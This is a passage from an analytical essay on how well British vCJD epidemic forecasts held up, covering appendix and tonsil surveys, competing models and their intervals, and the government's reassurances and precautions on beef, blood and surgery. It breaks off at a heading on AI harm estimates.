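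The survey results have two possible interpretations. Abnormal prion protein may occur at a low background rate in human lymphoid tissue for reasons unrelated to BSE, in which case the surveys are weak evidence about vCJD. Or people may have been eating small amounts of BSE-infected material in the late 1970s and again in the late 1990s, outside the years when researchers thought there was a risk.

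Some details favour the second interpretation. Both older positives came from operations in 1977–1979 and all five younger ones from people born in 1996–2000, so all seven are close in time to the BSE epidemic. The rate in the older samples was also only about a quarter of that in the second survey. But with so few positives, neither pattern is statistically significant. The staining looked the same in all the surveys, so it gave no sign of two different causes. Gill and colleagues find neither interpretation entirely satisfactory and think both could be partly true. A large survey in a country that never had BSE might settle the question, though they expect it to be even harder to carry out.

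Tests on a large collection of tonsils gave yet another result. By March 2010, laboratories had tested 85,000 samples with an automated method and found no positives. When pathologists stained 10,000 of these samples with antibodies, as in the appendix surveys, they found one positive follicle in one sample. The low rate is hard to compare with the others, partly because about half of all tonsil operations are on children under ten, and many of the children in this collection were too young to have eaten much infected beef.

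The surveys reduced the sampling error. After the first positive result, the upper end of the 95% interval was almost 1,800 times the lower end. In the second survey the interval was 282 to 801 per million, a factor of less than three. But nobody could turn the more precise rate into a better forecast of deaths, because that required knowing how early in an infection the test can detect it, how often the test is wrong, and what share of people with a positive appendix ever fall ill, none of which can be learned from a larger sample.

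Counting deaths had been useful because each vCJD death clearly meant that an infected person had reached the end of the incubation period. A measurement can only narrow a range if we know what it measures. Otherwise it may widen the range, as the single positive appendix did in 2003, because researchers have to allow for more pessimistic interpretations.

### Why so few patients?

*vCJD and Transfusion of Blood Components* (2013), a British risk assessment, noted that the large number of deaths people had feared had not occurred, but that there was evidence of a much larger number of infections. Unless the positive test results were false or had a cause other than BSE, there are two main explanations for this gap. Many infected people may never fall ill (silent or subclinical infection), or people with the MV and VV genotypes may also be infected and still be incubating the disease.

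Clarke and Ghani (2005) modelled both explanations in *Projections of the future course of the primary vCJD epidemic*. If most infections are silent, the survey and the death counts can both be right, and relatively few cases from beef are still to come. If other genotypes are susceptible, the number of cases rises at most fivefold, which they concluded cannot account for the discrepancy. A simple calculation supports their conclusion. MV and VV people make up about 60% of the population, so if infection is equally common in all genotypes, including them multiplies the number of infected people by only two and a half. But the first survey implied 27 times as many infections among people aged 10 to 30 alone as there had been deaths at all ages.

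There is some biological evidence for each explanation. Ritchie and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave vCJD to mice carrying the human prion protein gene. Mice with the MV genotype took longer to fall ill than those with MM. Mice with VV never showed symptoms, but some had signs of prion disease in their brains after death. Doctors also found the abnormal protein in the spleen of an MV patient who had received infected blood and died five years later without symptoms of vCJD. There is no way to tell whether that patient would have remained a silent carrier for life or fallen ill many years later.

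One hypothesis is that so many infections stay silent because the protein may multiply in the brain only above a threshold dose. Chen and Wang measure doses in a unit that would infect half of the cattle that ate it. They estimate that the average exposed person ate less than one unit and that the threshold for vCJD is about 14 units. But they chose the threshold to make their model reproduce the recorded number of cases, so this match is not evidence for the hypothesis.

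After fifteen more years with very few new patients, Gill and colleagues go further than Clarke and Ghani. They think it possible that nobody whose appendix tested positive in these surveys will ever develop symptoms.

### The long tail of 2010

Silent infection makes future cases from beef less likely, but it could also lead to a large epidemic through blood transfusions. A person who never falls ill can give blood for decades, and by 2010 doctors had linked three vCJD cases to transfusions. Garske and Ghani built a model that includes transfusion and all three genotypes. They ran 80 simulations for each of about 1.6 million combinations of parameter values. They gave more weight to combinations that reproduced the known deaths, the patients' ages and genotypes, the three transfusion cases and the three positive appendices from the first survey.

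The median projection was 390 future cases through 2179, with a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000. Very few of these came from MM people who had eaten infected beef, the group that accounts for nearly all past cases. Beef could still cause a median of 91 cases among MV people. Garske and Ghani estimated that group's mean incubation period at 34 years, with an interval of 19 to 73. The largest share of cases, with a median of 260 and an upper limit of 2,700, came from transfusions that doctors would be unlikely to trace, mainly because of silent infections.

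Garske and Ghani expected a second peak between 2020 and 2035, most likely of about ten cases a year but possibly anywhere from 1 to 65. They found no scenario in which the epidemic sustained itself, because each infected person would infect far fewer than one other on average. Roberts and colleagues note that no second wave has appeared so far.

By 2010 fewer than five people a year were developing vCJD, yet the upper limit of the projections was higher than it had been in 2003. Part of the reason is that Garske and Ghani included transfusions and the MV and VV genotypes, which the 2003 projections had left out. They therefore needed to know how infectious blood is, how susceptible MV and VV people are, and what share of infections never cause symptoms. The data could not determine any of these, so Garske and Ghani let each one vary from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the outset,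 and the long tail of their projections depends heavily on those choices.

An earlier model that covered only transfusions had produced much smaller numbers. LSHTM's *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* gives the model's worst case as 300 future deaths with the precautions then in place, or about 50 if only biologically plausible scenarios are included.

Garske and Ghani also left the tonsil results out of their fit, on the advice of the government's expert committee, because the appendix survey gave the more precautionary figure. Including tens of thousands of negative samples would probably have lowered the estimates of carriers and future transfusion cases. Leaving them out is defensible for deciding how carefully to protect the blood supply, but it means that 390 was not a neutral best guess.

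## How far could the stated vCJD intervals be trusted?

Between October 2001 and January 2002, three teams published forecasts of the vCJD epidemic using almost the same short list of patients. One put the upper limit at 403 cases, another at several thousand, and the third at 50,000 deaths or more. The count eventually stopped at 178, so none of the limits was too low. But they differ by a factor of more than a hundred because each also depended on the team's assumptions.

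### Three limits from one list of patients

Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001), a French-led team, gave the lowest figures in *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, with an estimated total of 205 cases and a 95% interval reaching up to 403. They assumed that all infections occurred between 1980 and 1989, that incubation periods follow a log-normal curve, and that the risk of developing the disease falls exponentially with age after 15. On these assumptions, they estimated a mean incubation period of 16.7 years, with an interval of 12.4 to 23.2.

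That estimate relies heavily on the patients' ages. Someone who falls ill at 28 was infected at 11 if the incubation period was 17 years, or at 16 if it was 12 years. So an assumption about the age at which people are most susceptible is also, indirectly, an assumption about the incubation period.

In *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, Huillard d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001) allowed a very wide range of mean incubation periods, including some longer than a human life. Their upper limit was therefore only several thousand cases, even with several million infections.

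Anderson's group at Imperial College wrote in May 2001 that it could not rule out tens of thousands of cases. *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002), the group's next forecast, gave a 95% interval of 50 to 50,000 future deaths. The best-fitting epidemics had between 100 and 1,000 deaths, but the model fitted almost equally well for any number below 10,000. The upper limit would rise to 150,000 if BSE had also become established in British sheep.

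The Independent's *'Less than 200 people may die from CJD'* attributed the gap between the forecasts to the incubation period, which Valleron's team put at 17 years, compared with 60 in more pessimistic models. Ferguson and colleagues thought it arose because the two lower forecasts had modelled changes in people's exposure to BSE more crudely.

When the Imperial group varied its assumptions about exposure, its upper limit ranged from 40,000 to 100,000. That factor of two and a half is far too small to explain the gap between 403 and 50,000. Ruling out mean incubation periods of more than 60 years only lowered the limit to 35,000, so the most extreme values weren't the main cause either. Much of the gap probably comes from mean incubation periods between about 23 years, where Valleron's interval ended, and 60 years.

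A French review supports this explanation. *Épidémie de nouveau variant de la maladie de Creutzfeldt-Jakob au Royaume-Uni* (Alpérovitch and Huillard d'Aignaux, 2002) compared five models and found that all of them predicted between 500 and 2,000 cases if the mean incubation period was 15 to 20 years. Models that had seemed to disagree by orders of magnitude differed by only a factor of four once they shared this input. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they all rely on the same uncertain number, and here all five predictions were wrong because the mean was nearer 12 years.

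Other scientists were sceptical of the lowest upper limit at the time. Simon Cousens, whose own team had just published the limit of several thousand, was "surprised they can say with such certainty" that there would be no more than about 400 cases, according to Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*. Graham Medley, an epidemiologist who later co-wrote the 2025 forecast, thought accurate prediction was impossible with so little data.

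### What the intervals left out

A conventional 95% interval accounts for chance variation in the data but assumes the model is right. In *Uncertainty due to model choice in variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease projections*, the biostatistician Peter Bacchetti (2004) argued that chance variation was the smaller part of the uncertainty for vCJD. He built other plausible models that fitted the data about as well as the published ones, and their upper bounds were between 100 and 20,000 times higher.

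The crucial assumption is how an infected person's risk of dying from vCJD changes over time. The risk eventually peaks and then falls under a log-normal curve, but grows by the same percentage every year under a Gompertz curve. Bacchetti found that the Gompertz curve fitted the deaths up to early 2002 quite well, and considered it an obvious choice for a pessimistic projection.

A made-up example shows how much the death toll depends on what happens to the risk in later years. A million people are infected at the same moment, and vCJD is the only cause of death. Three of them die in the fifth year, and the annual risk then grows by 30% a year. By the end of the twelfth year about 70 people have died, 19 of them in that year, which is not far from the real British record. If the risk then stays constant, about 530 more people die over the next 28 years. If it keeps growing by 30% a year,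 more than 100,000 do. The first twelve years are identical in both cases, so we couldn't tell from any analysis of those years which case we were in.

In *Modelling the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in the UK* (2003), Valleron's team tried log-normal, gamma and Weibull curves, got totals between 183 and 304, and concluded that the shape of the curve made no difference. But the risk does not grow exponentially under any of those curves. The team showed that the result was stable among fairly similar models, but did not test the kind of model that worried Bacchetti.

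Bacchetti also questioned how other researchers had used the patients' ages. Valleron's team and the Imperial group had taken the stable average age as evidence that age affects the risk of catching the infection, not how soon an infected person falls ill. Bacchetti's *Age and Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2003) tested the alternative that age affects only the risk of dying once infected, with that risk peaking in a person's twenties. The test used the 121 deaths up to the end of 2002 and assumed about 1.2 million infections.

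| | Rise in average age at death, per year |
|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 26 days |
| Age affects the risk of infection | 214 days |
| Age affects the risk of death after infection | 34 days |

The alternative fitted better, though not overwhelmingly. When Bacchetti simulated epidemics in which age affected only infection, a difference in fit this large appeared in 75 of 2,000 runs. The result matters because the stable ages were one of the Imperial group's main reasons for lowering its upper limit. That argument works if the patients so far are a large share of all infected young people, but not if infections vastly outnumber cases.

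Bacchetti also argued that a paper considering these other models would have reached a much weaker conclusion and been less suitable for a leading general journal. He suggested that scientific publishing may therefore discourage researchers from assessing uncertainty thoroughly. This is plausible, and the two lower forecasts of 2001 did both appear in *Science*. But *Nature* published the range of 63 to 136,000 in 2000 and the range of 50 to 50,000 in 2002, so a very wide range did not rule out publication in a leading journal. There are too few vCJD papers to test the idea properly.

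Deaths fell almost to zero over the following decade, which is hard to reconcile with the exponentially growing risk in the pessimistic models. Bacchetti's highest projections were therefore much further from the truth than the forecasts he criticised. However, his argument was about what the data could rule out in 2002, which the later deaths do not change.

### How the 2025 forecast weighs its assumptions

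The 2025 forecast by Roberts and colleagues shows a more open way of handling unknown inputs. Nearly all its uncertainty concerns people with the MV and VV genotypes. The model combines each value it tries for this group's susceptibility with mean incubation periods from 2.5 to 75 years. Each pair of values gives an expected number of cases for every year. The pair then receives a weight equal to the probability of what doctors actually saw, one case in 2016 and no others. If yearly cases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the formula simplifies to:

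weight = (expected cases in 2016) × e^−(expected cases in all years so far)

Each pair of values for mean incubation period and susceptibility gets more weight if it makes a case in 2016 more likely, and less weight for each unobserved case it predicts. The pair with the highest weight has a mean incubation period of 30 years and a susceptibility of 0.7% of the MM rate.

The forecast is the weighted average over all the pairs. Suppose there were only two. Under pair A, the expected number of cases is 0.05 in 2016, 1 in all years so far and 1 in the future. Under pair B, the figures are 0.2, 4 and 20. The formula gives A about five times the weight of B, so the average is about 4 future cases. B contributes four-fifths of that average, although it has only a sixth of the weight. Unlikely but severe scenarios can dominate a mean, so the forecast depends heavily on which of them the researchers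 include.

Roberts and colleagues also asked what would change if doctors had missed some past cases among MV and VV people, and repeated all the calculations with the Cauchy curve. The table gives the mean number of further cases.

| Missed past cases | Log-normal curve | Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| One | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Four | 4.9 | 17.9 |

The highest mean is more than six times the lowest, and surveillance data cannot show which cell is right. Cases may have been missed, because only a post-mortem examination of the brain can confirm vCJD, and the share of suspected CJD patients who have one has fallen from 70–80% two decades ago to below 10%. The one confirmed MV patient also looked more like a case of ordinary CJD. The limit of four missed cases is the expert judgement of a government advisory committee, which considered a higher number highly implausible.

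The worst case of 65 is not included in this weighting. It could happen only if doctors have already missed several cases, and cases would then peak at a few a year in the early 2030s.

The Cauchy version's 0% chance of no further cases, down from 48%, is an example of false precision. It seems to come from adding a fixed 1.9 future cases among MM people to every result, as if that number were certain. If 1.9 is the mean of a Poisson distribution, there is a 15% chance of no future MM cases.

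The researchers also tested the model by fitting it to the earlier part of the record and predicting the rest.

| Fitted to cases up to | Years predicted | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007–2023 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 2008 | 2009–2023 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 2010 | 2011–2023 | 1.6 | 6 |

All three predictions were too low, by factors of about 2.6 to 4. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to a slight rise in cases between 2008 and 2011 that the model missed, and emphasise that the fitted incubation period hardly changed between tests. That stability is reassuring about the average incubation period, but a forecast of the last cases depends on the tail. If the true expected number were 6.8, 18 or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 times. The tests share most of their later cases, so they are closer to one failure than to three separate ones. Still, the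 log-normal tail was evidently too thin, which is a reason to take the Cauchy results seriously. When the researchers used later cases to reconstruct earlier ones, the model gave too many: 148 instead of 104, 138 instead of 56, and 26 instead of 23.

These tests mostly concern MM people, because nearly all the cases were MM, but most of the 2.7 future cases would be in people with other genotypes. Only one case has been confirmed in those genotypes, so nobody can test that part of the model in the same way. Still, an error by a factor of four would only raise the 2.7 cases to about 11, and none of the versions comes near the old projections of thousands.

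### Scoring the projections

Most of the older forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Some counted all cases and others only future ones, so the last column gives the outcome on the same measure as each forecast. The totals include three transfusion cases and one MV case that most of the models did not cover, but including them makes little difference.

| Forecast | Projected number | Outcome |
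|---|---|---|
| 1997, mean incubation 10 years | 75 to 213 future cases | 164 |
| 1997, 15 years | 107 to 1,595 | 164 |
| 1997, 20 years | 162 to 12,000 | 164 |
| 1997, 25 years | 245 to 80,000 | 164 |
| Imperial group, 2000 | 63 to 136,000 deaths in total | 178 |
| Huillard d'Aignaux's team, 2001 | At most several thousand cases | 178 |
| Valleron's team, 2001 | 205 cases in total, at most 403 | 178 |
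| Imperial group, 2002 | 50 to 50,000 deaths from 2001 | 94 |
| French review, 2002 | 500 to 2,000 cases in total | 178 |
| Imperial group, 2003, deaths alone | 40 deaths from 2003 (9 to 540) | 57 |
| Imperial group, 2003, with appendix survey | 100 deaths from 2003 (10 to 2,600) | 57 |
| Garske and Ghani, 2010 | 390 future cases by 2179 (84 to 3,000) | 6 in 2011–2023 |

The 25-year projection of 1997 and the range in the French review were both too high because they assumed incubation periods that were too long. The 2010 forecast could still come true, but only with a large second wave.

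The other ranges contain the outcome, but the widest, 63 to 136,000, would have contained the outcome of almost any epidemic that people seriously expected. The outcome also lies near the bottom of the early ranges. On a logarithmic scale, 178 is about an eighth of the way up the 2000 range, and 94 is about a tenth of the way up the 2002 range. By contrast, the 57 deaths after 2002 fall close to the middle of the 2003 interval based on deaths alone.

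We can't tell from the vCJD projections whether 95% intervals made this way would contain the outcome about 95% of the time. Checking that would require forecasts of many different epidemics. These projections cover a single epidemic and use overlapping data, so if one was too high, the others were likely to be too high for the same reason.

The intervals also depended on the statistical method. The Imperial group's upper limit fell from about 140,000 in 2000 to 50,000 in 2002, and Ferguson and colleagues attributed the drop largely to a change in their statistical methods. Readers who followed only the headline numbers could easily have taken the lower figure for good news about the disease.

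### Was the best forecast lucky?

Among the 2001 forecasts, Valleron's came closest, with a central estimate only 15% too high. Doctors had already diagnosed 111 patients, so the possible totals up to its upper limit spanned about half an order of magnitude.

There is a good case that this was skill. The team estimated the incubation period from the patients instead of trying out arbitrary values, and made fuller use of their ages. With so few patients, a model with few unknowns was sensible. The team also made a prediction that could soon have proved wrong. Deaths had just risen from 15 to 28 in a year, but the model correctly implied that the epidemic had already peaked.

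The first argument for luck is that the model treated the risk of infection as constant up to the age of 15, which Bacchetti found that the data ruled out. Valleron's own team let the risk vary during childhood in *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* (Boëlle, Cesbron and Valleron, 2004), and found that it peaked between 15 and 20. The estimated mean incubation period fell to 13.2 years and the projected total to 172. They concluded that the earlier model had probably exaggerated the risk to young children.

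The original estimate of the incubation period was also too high. Later estimates of about 12 years fall just below the team's interval for this parameter, which Valleron called the most important in predicting the epidemic. The team had predicted that older patients would appear later in the epidemic, but this prediction is absent from the 2004 version.

The forecast also left out people with the MV and VV genotypes. According to The Independent, the total could exceed 403 if the assumptions about genetic resistance were wrong, but should be no more than 1,000. Prion researchers quoted by MDedge warned that estimates that assumed uniform genetic susceptibility "could be substantial underestimations". So far only one confirmed patient has had an MV or VV genotype, but nobody could have known that in 2001.

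The central estimate of 205 was therefore a reasonable judgement, and the Imperial group's best-fitting epidemics were also mostly below 1,000. The upper limit of 403 is much harder to defend as a limit on actual cases. Suppose a careful reader in 2001 thought the model was 80% likely to be right, and that if it was wrong there was an even chance of more than 403 cases. That reader would have put the probability of exceeding the limit at about 12%, nearly five times the 2.5% that the interval implied. Ten of those 12 percentage points came from doubt about the model, so more precise calculations within the model would hardly have reduced the total.

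## How did the British government report and act on the vCJD risk?

Until March 1996 ministers told the public that British beef was safe, although their own advisers had told them that nobody could be sure. After then the government took precautions, some of them very expensive, against a death toll it could not estimate. In the most useful analyses of those precautions, researchers looked for decisions that would be right whether vCJD killed a few hundred people or many thousands.

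### From "remote" to "perfectly safe"

As soon as vets at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) diagnosed BSE in 1986, they recognised that it might infect people, though they thought this unlikely. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's case study for the European Environment Agency, reports that in early 1988 a senior official told colleagues there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". This was a fair summary of what was known. Over the next two years, ministers stopped acknowledging in public that a risk could not be ruled out.

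In mid-1988 the government set up a small working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. Its report, published in February 1989, called the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Jensen (2004), in *BSE in the UK*, traces much of the later failure to this report, because it did not make its reasoning clear and left its attitude to uncertainty implicit. For example, Southwood's group did not recommend removing the brains of apparently healthy cattle from human food. Southwood explained in 1996 that the idea had seemed "a no-goer", since MAFF already found the group's proposals revolutionary. But anyone reading the recommendations in 1989 could easily have concluded that the scientists thought the brains were safe.

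Jensen points out that government statements based on the report then left out the uncertainty altogether. In May 1990 the government's expert committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), told policymakers they would not be justified in saying categorically that there was no risk. On 7 June the agriculture minister assured MPs there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

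The phrase "no evidence" was true but gave people very little information, because vCJD takes so long to appear. On the incubation curve that Roberts and colleagues later fitted, only about one infected person in 800 falls ill within five years. Even if beef had already infected thousands of people by 1990, almost no cases would have appeared by then.

Sir Kenneth Calman, a former chief medical officer, told the official inquiry into BSE that by "safe" he had meant a negligible risk, not zero risk, as FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998) reports. He said that we call a driver safe without meaning that the driver will never have an accident. The comparison is weaker than it looks because we know roughly how often careful drivers crash, but nobody in the early 1990s knew how often beef infected people. "Negligible" was therefore also a guess.

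### Why the Inquiry spoke of sedation

Officials feared how the public and foreign buyers would react. When MAFF's chief veterinary officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" for drastic measures and to other countries rejecting British cattle. The ministry at first decided against making farmers report cases, partly because this might suggest that it knew of a danger in meat or milk. It told its laboratory staff not to discuss the disease with outsiders. The chief medical officer heard about BSE only in March 1988, 17 months after MAFF.

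MAFF also had conflicting duties to support farmers and the food industry and to protect people from unsafe food. The IRGC (2018), which studies how institutions govern risk, thinks this conflict probably contributed to the ministry's "most optimistic view" of the danger.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, took evidence from more than 600 witnesses. It concluded that the object of the government's approach to informing the public "was sedation". Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, told the Commons that the previous government had not trusted people to understand complex questions of risk (Hansard, 2001).

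The BSE Inquiry did not accuse the government of hiding research. News reports covered the discovery that cats had caught a similar disease, for instance, but officials never told the public that these cases had led scientists to think human infection more likely. The Inquiry also found that some official statements failed to explain that beef was safe only if everyone followed the precautions, and people took these statements to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all.

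In December 1995, ministers and officials enlisted SEAC to reassure the public about beef, according to The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*. They invited its chairman, John Pattison, to write to a newspaper. His letter expressed "a high degree of confidence" in the beef on sale because of the measures SEAC had recommended.

Those measures relied on slaughterhouses removing the riskiest offal. Inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995 and found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. According to Hansard, the Inquiry found that scientific advisers did not always have the full picture of enforcement. The reassurance may have made enforcement worse. A representative of the people who enforced the rules said the official message had made the work seem like "a bit of window dressing".

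Three months after Pattison's letter, the government announced that beef had probably given people vCJD. The BSE Inquiry said the earlier impression that BSE could not infect people was a significant factor in the public's "feeling of betrayal". Five years later, one MP told the Commons that farmers and the families of patients still felt bitterly betrayed, and another read out questions from a victim's parents, who asked why no one was standing trial.

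### Precautions that reassurance ruled out

Once ministers had called beef perfectly safe, any new safety rule raised the question of why it was needed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that this stopped MAFF from taking several cheap precautions. In September 1989, officials discussed the danger of mechanically recovered meat, which is stripped from bones by machine and can contain nerve tissue. They noticed that a ban would make it harder to justify allowing other risky material in food, and the minutes record that it "was agreed not to raise it".

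A few months later, environmental health officers asked the ministry to make slaughterhouses take the meat off cattle heads before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate the meat. The change would have cost very little. Ministers were inclined to agree, but civil servants persuaded them not to act. A senior official argued that new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for controls on spinal cords, and then on nerves and lymph nodes that nobody could remove.

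Similar considerations had shaped the 1989 offal ban. Officials chose the tissues partly because slaughterhouses could remove them easily and they were worth little. The ban exempted calves under six months old because removing their spinal cords would have raised costs.

The Inquiry still concluded that the government had been anxious to protect human health, that its main decisions had been appropriate although often late or badly enforced, and that MAFF had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the last conclusion hard to reconcile with the evidence. In 1989, for example, Britain refused a European request to stop exporting the kind of feed it had already banned for its own cattle, and exports to the rest of the European Community doubled that year.

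The official's advice on the head meat, at least, supports them, because the official openly weighed the export trade against a safety measure. But the Inquiry's explanation could hold even if nobody put farmers first. Officials who sincerely believed that the risk was remote had good reason to think that alarm would do more harm than BSE.

### Openness without a forecast

In February 2001, when 86 people had died of vCJD, an MP asked Brown whether the government was ready for many more cases. Brown said he could not forecast the number of victims because nobody knew how many people were already infected, but he was confident that current food controls protected the public. This was better than the answers given in 1990 because it separated past exposure, which was unknown, from present exposure, which the government could limit. He did not give the House the published range of 63 to 136,000.

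Ministers had to set up compensation and care without knowing how many people would need them. The Lancet suggested that the budgets might have to be unlimited. The government began with interim payments of £25,000 to each affected family.

The government also changed how it handled scientific advice. A new Food Standards Agency, whose main aim was to protect consumers, held its board meetings in public and published its advice to ministers. When SEAC advised on beef sold on the bone, it set out the likely consequences of several options and left the decision to ministers. These were improvements, though Jensen found that the new agency still did not fully explain the assumptions behind its advice on possible BSE in sheep.

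### Protecting the blood supply

The government treated blood differently from beef. From the time doctors identified vCJD, it assumed that a transfusion might pass on the infection. From late 1999, before doctors had identified any case of vCJD from blood, blood services removed the white cells from every donation because these cells might carry much of the infectivity. In the same year, manufacturers of products such as clotting agents switched from British to imported plasma, the liquid part of blood.

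Three patients developed vCJD after a transfusion, and a fourth carried the infection without symptoms. All four had received their blood between 1996 and 1999, before white-cell removal began. This timing is consistent with white-cell removal having worked, but there were probably also fewer donors close to falling ill after 1999. In 2004 the blood services stopped taking blood from people who had received a transfusion, so that the infection could not pass through a chain of donors.

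To judge whether further measures were worthwhile, analysts at the Department of Health had to estimate how many infections donated blood might cause. They did not know how many donors were infected, how infectious their blood was, or which recipients would fall ill. Their early models used a cautious value for each unknown, and some of the results turned out to be impossible.

*vCJD and Transfusion of Blood Components* shows how this can happen. If one donor in 2,000 is infected and hospitals transfuse two million units of red cells a year, about 1,000 infected units reach patients each year. Suppose every infected unit infects its recipient, only the 40% of recipients with the MM genotype can fall ill within about ten years, and a quarter of those live that long. Each year of transfusions would then lead to about 100 cases. The years 1992 to 1999 alone would have produced about 800 cases,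 but doctors found three.

None of these inputs looks absurd on its own, but together they overshoot by a factor of more than 250. The analysts therefore kept only combinations that agreed with the record, including the absence of expected cases. They call this absence negative evidence, and say it is easy to overlook because it builds up gradually as nothing happens.

In 2013 the remaining scenarios ranged from almost no further cases linked to red cells to about 1,000 over 60 years. About half of these cases would come from transfusions already given, so no new precaution could prevent them. For future red-cell transfusions, the central estimate was about 160 cases, with an upper limit of 460. For fresh frozen plasma, it was 45, with an upper limit of 120. These smaller figures were the relevant ones for deciding on new precautions, because the precautions could not avert more cases than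 that. Doctors had found no further transfusion cases by early 2025.

### Cleaning surgical instruments

Surgery was another possible route of transmission. Prions stick to steel and can survive the heat that hospitals use to sterilise instruments, so an operation on someone who was infected but had no symptoms could expose later patients. In 2001 the government began a £200 million programme to improve how hospitals decontaminated instruments.

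The Department of Health had designed a model to inform this decision under very large uncertainty. Nobody knew how many surgical patients were infected, how much tissue stayed on an instrument after cleaning, or how little of it could infect someone. The analysts ran the model over wide ranges of these values and looked for conclusions that stayed the same. The estimated number of infections from surgery varied enormously, but the quality of decontamination mattered across the range.

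A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose hospitals carry out 100,000 operations a year in which instruments touch potentially infectious tissue, then reuse each set on one more patient.

| | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients infected | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a used instrument infects the next patient | 1% | 50% |
| New infections a year | 0.1 | 50 |
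| New infections if cleaning removes 90% of the remaining tissue | 0.01 | 5 |

The two cases differ by a factor of 500, but in both, better cleaning that cuts the dose by 90% prevents 90% of the infections if risk is proportional to dose. It would prevent fewer if the dirtiest instruments carried far more than an infectious dose, because removing 90% of a hundred infectious doses still leaves ten. So it was especially important to improve the hospitals with the worst cleaning.

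This showed that the money was going to a step that mattered in all the scenarios, but not that the programme was worth £200 million, since estimates of the infections prevented still ranged from almost none to dozens a year. Cleaner instruments also protect patients from ordinary infections, a benefit that did not depend on vCJD. Doctors have not traced any case of vCJD to surgery.

In 2001 hospitals in England switched to disposable instruments for tonsil operations as a precaution, since tonsils can contain the vCJD agent. Surgeons reported more bleeding, and the government went back to reusable instruments before the end of the year. The precaution had exposed patients to a known, immediate risk in order to avoid one that may have been close to zero.

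### Meat from older cattle

In 1996 the government banned the sale of meat from cattle over thirty months old, the animals most likely to be highly infectious. The rule was simple and easy to check, but farmers had to send many healthy animals to be destroyed, and the government paid for them.

By the early 2000s, BSE was far rarer and laboratories could test each carcass for it. When the Food Standards Agency reviewed the rule, modellers estimated how many more people would die of vCJD if testing replaced it. Assuming, pessimistically, that vCJD would eventually kill 5,000 people in all, they found that the switch would add about 0.04 deaths over 60 years. The uncertainty was more than 40-fold, but 40 times 0.04 is only 1.6 deaths.

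The estimate could be this low despite the doubt about the total because nearly all of the 5,000 deaths would come from meat people had already eaten. If BSE infected people more easily than the modellers assumed, deaths from both past and future exposure would rise. Scaling the estimate up in proportion to the highest projection of 2000, 136,000 deaths, gives about one extra death. Even if that figure were also 40 times too low, the result would be about 44 deaths over 60 years. The decision depended on how much infection remained in British cattle, for which there was good evidence.

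### The dispute over cost

In 1998 the government's agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the BSE crisis between 1996 and 2001. Most of this was compensation to farmers for their older cattle and support for slaughterhouses and rendering plants. Critics have argued that these late measures cost far more than earlier ones would have and achieved little, because most people who would ever develop vCJD were already infected.

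The earlier options were cheaper. Farmers reported about 1,200 cattle with symptoms of BSE in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and most of those animals became human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that paying farmers to destroy them would have cost about £1.5 million, less than a two-thousandth of the later bill. This would not have stopped the epidemic, because most infected cattle had no symptoms. But sick cattle are among the most infectious, and officials knew at the time that they might be dangerous.

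The defence of the late measures is that nobody in 1996 could know how few people would die. In 1999 the prion researcher John Collinge still thought there could eventually be anywhere from about 100 to a million further cases. The death toll greatly affects the cost per death avoided of the most drastic option, slaughtering almost the whole national herd in the late 1980s, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone put at £12–15 billion. The slaughter would have cost £67–84 million per death avoided if it had prevented all 178 cases, but around £100,000 if it had prevented 136,000 deaths.

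This is a good defence of what the government did in 1996, when it also had to rescue an industry that had lost its customers and export markets. It is a weaker defence of the last years of the thirty-month rule. By then the modellers had shown that replacing the rule was safe even if the death toll ran into the thousands. Even if keeping the rule had cost only £1 million more than testing, each death avoided would have cost £25 million, and the actual difference was far larger. British transport planners at the time valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million.

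Some experts thought the spending mainly served to calm exaggerated public fears. That is probably part of the explanation, but officials also had little credibility to argue for relaxing the rules after ten years of misplaced reassurance.

### How long the precautions lasted

The government and its agencies have since relaxed many of these measures, some much faster than others.

| Precaution | Began | Relaxed | Time in force |
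|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable instruments for tonsil operations | 2001 | 2001 | Under a year |
| Ban on selling beef on the bone | 1997 | 1999 | 2 years |
| Ban on meat from cattle over thirty months | 1996 | 2005 | 9 years |
| No British plasma in antibody treatments | 1999 | 2021 | 22 years |

The government changed the thirty-month rule more than two years after the Food Standards Agency recommended it, and permanently kept cattle born before August 1996 out of the food supply. Officials were not always open about relaxing the rules. In November 2000 The Lancet complained that the agency had quietly lifted part of the ban on calves' offal the month before, apparently to help the beef industry.

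The restrictions on blood lasted longest. The appendix surveys had suggested that thousands of people might carry the infection, and no one could routinely test donors for it. In 2019 the government's advisers recommended that hospitals stop importing plasma for transfusions to people born since 1996. In 2021, when imported supplies were under strain, the medicines regulator allowed manufacturers to use British plasma for antibody treatments again. Blood services kept removing white cells from donations, which also makes ordinary transfusion reactions less common.

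## How far apart are estimates of harm from AI, and what separates them?

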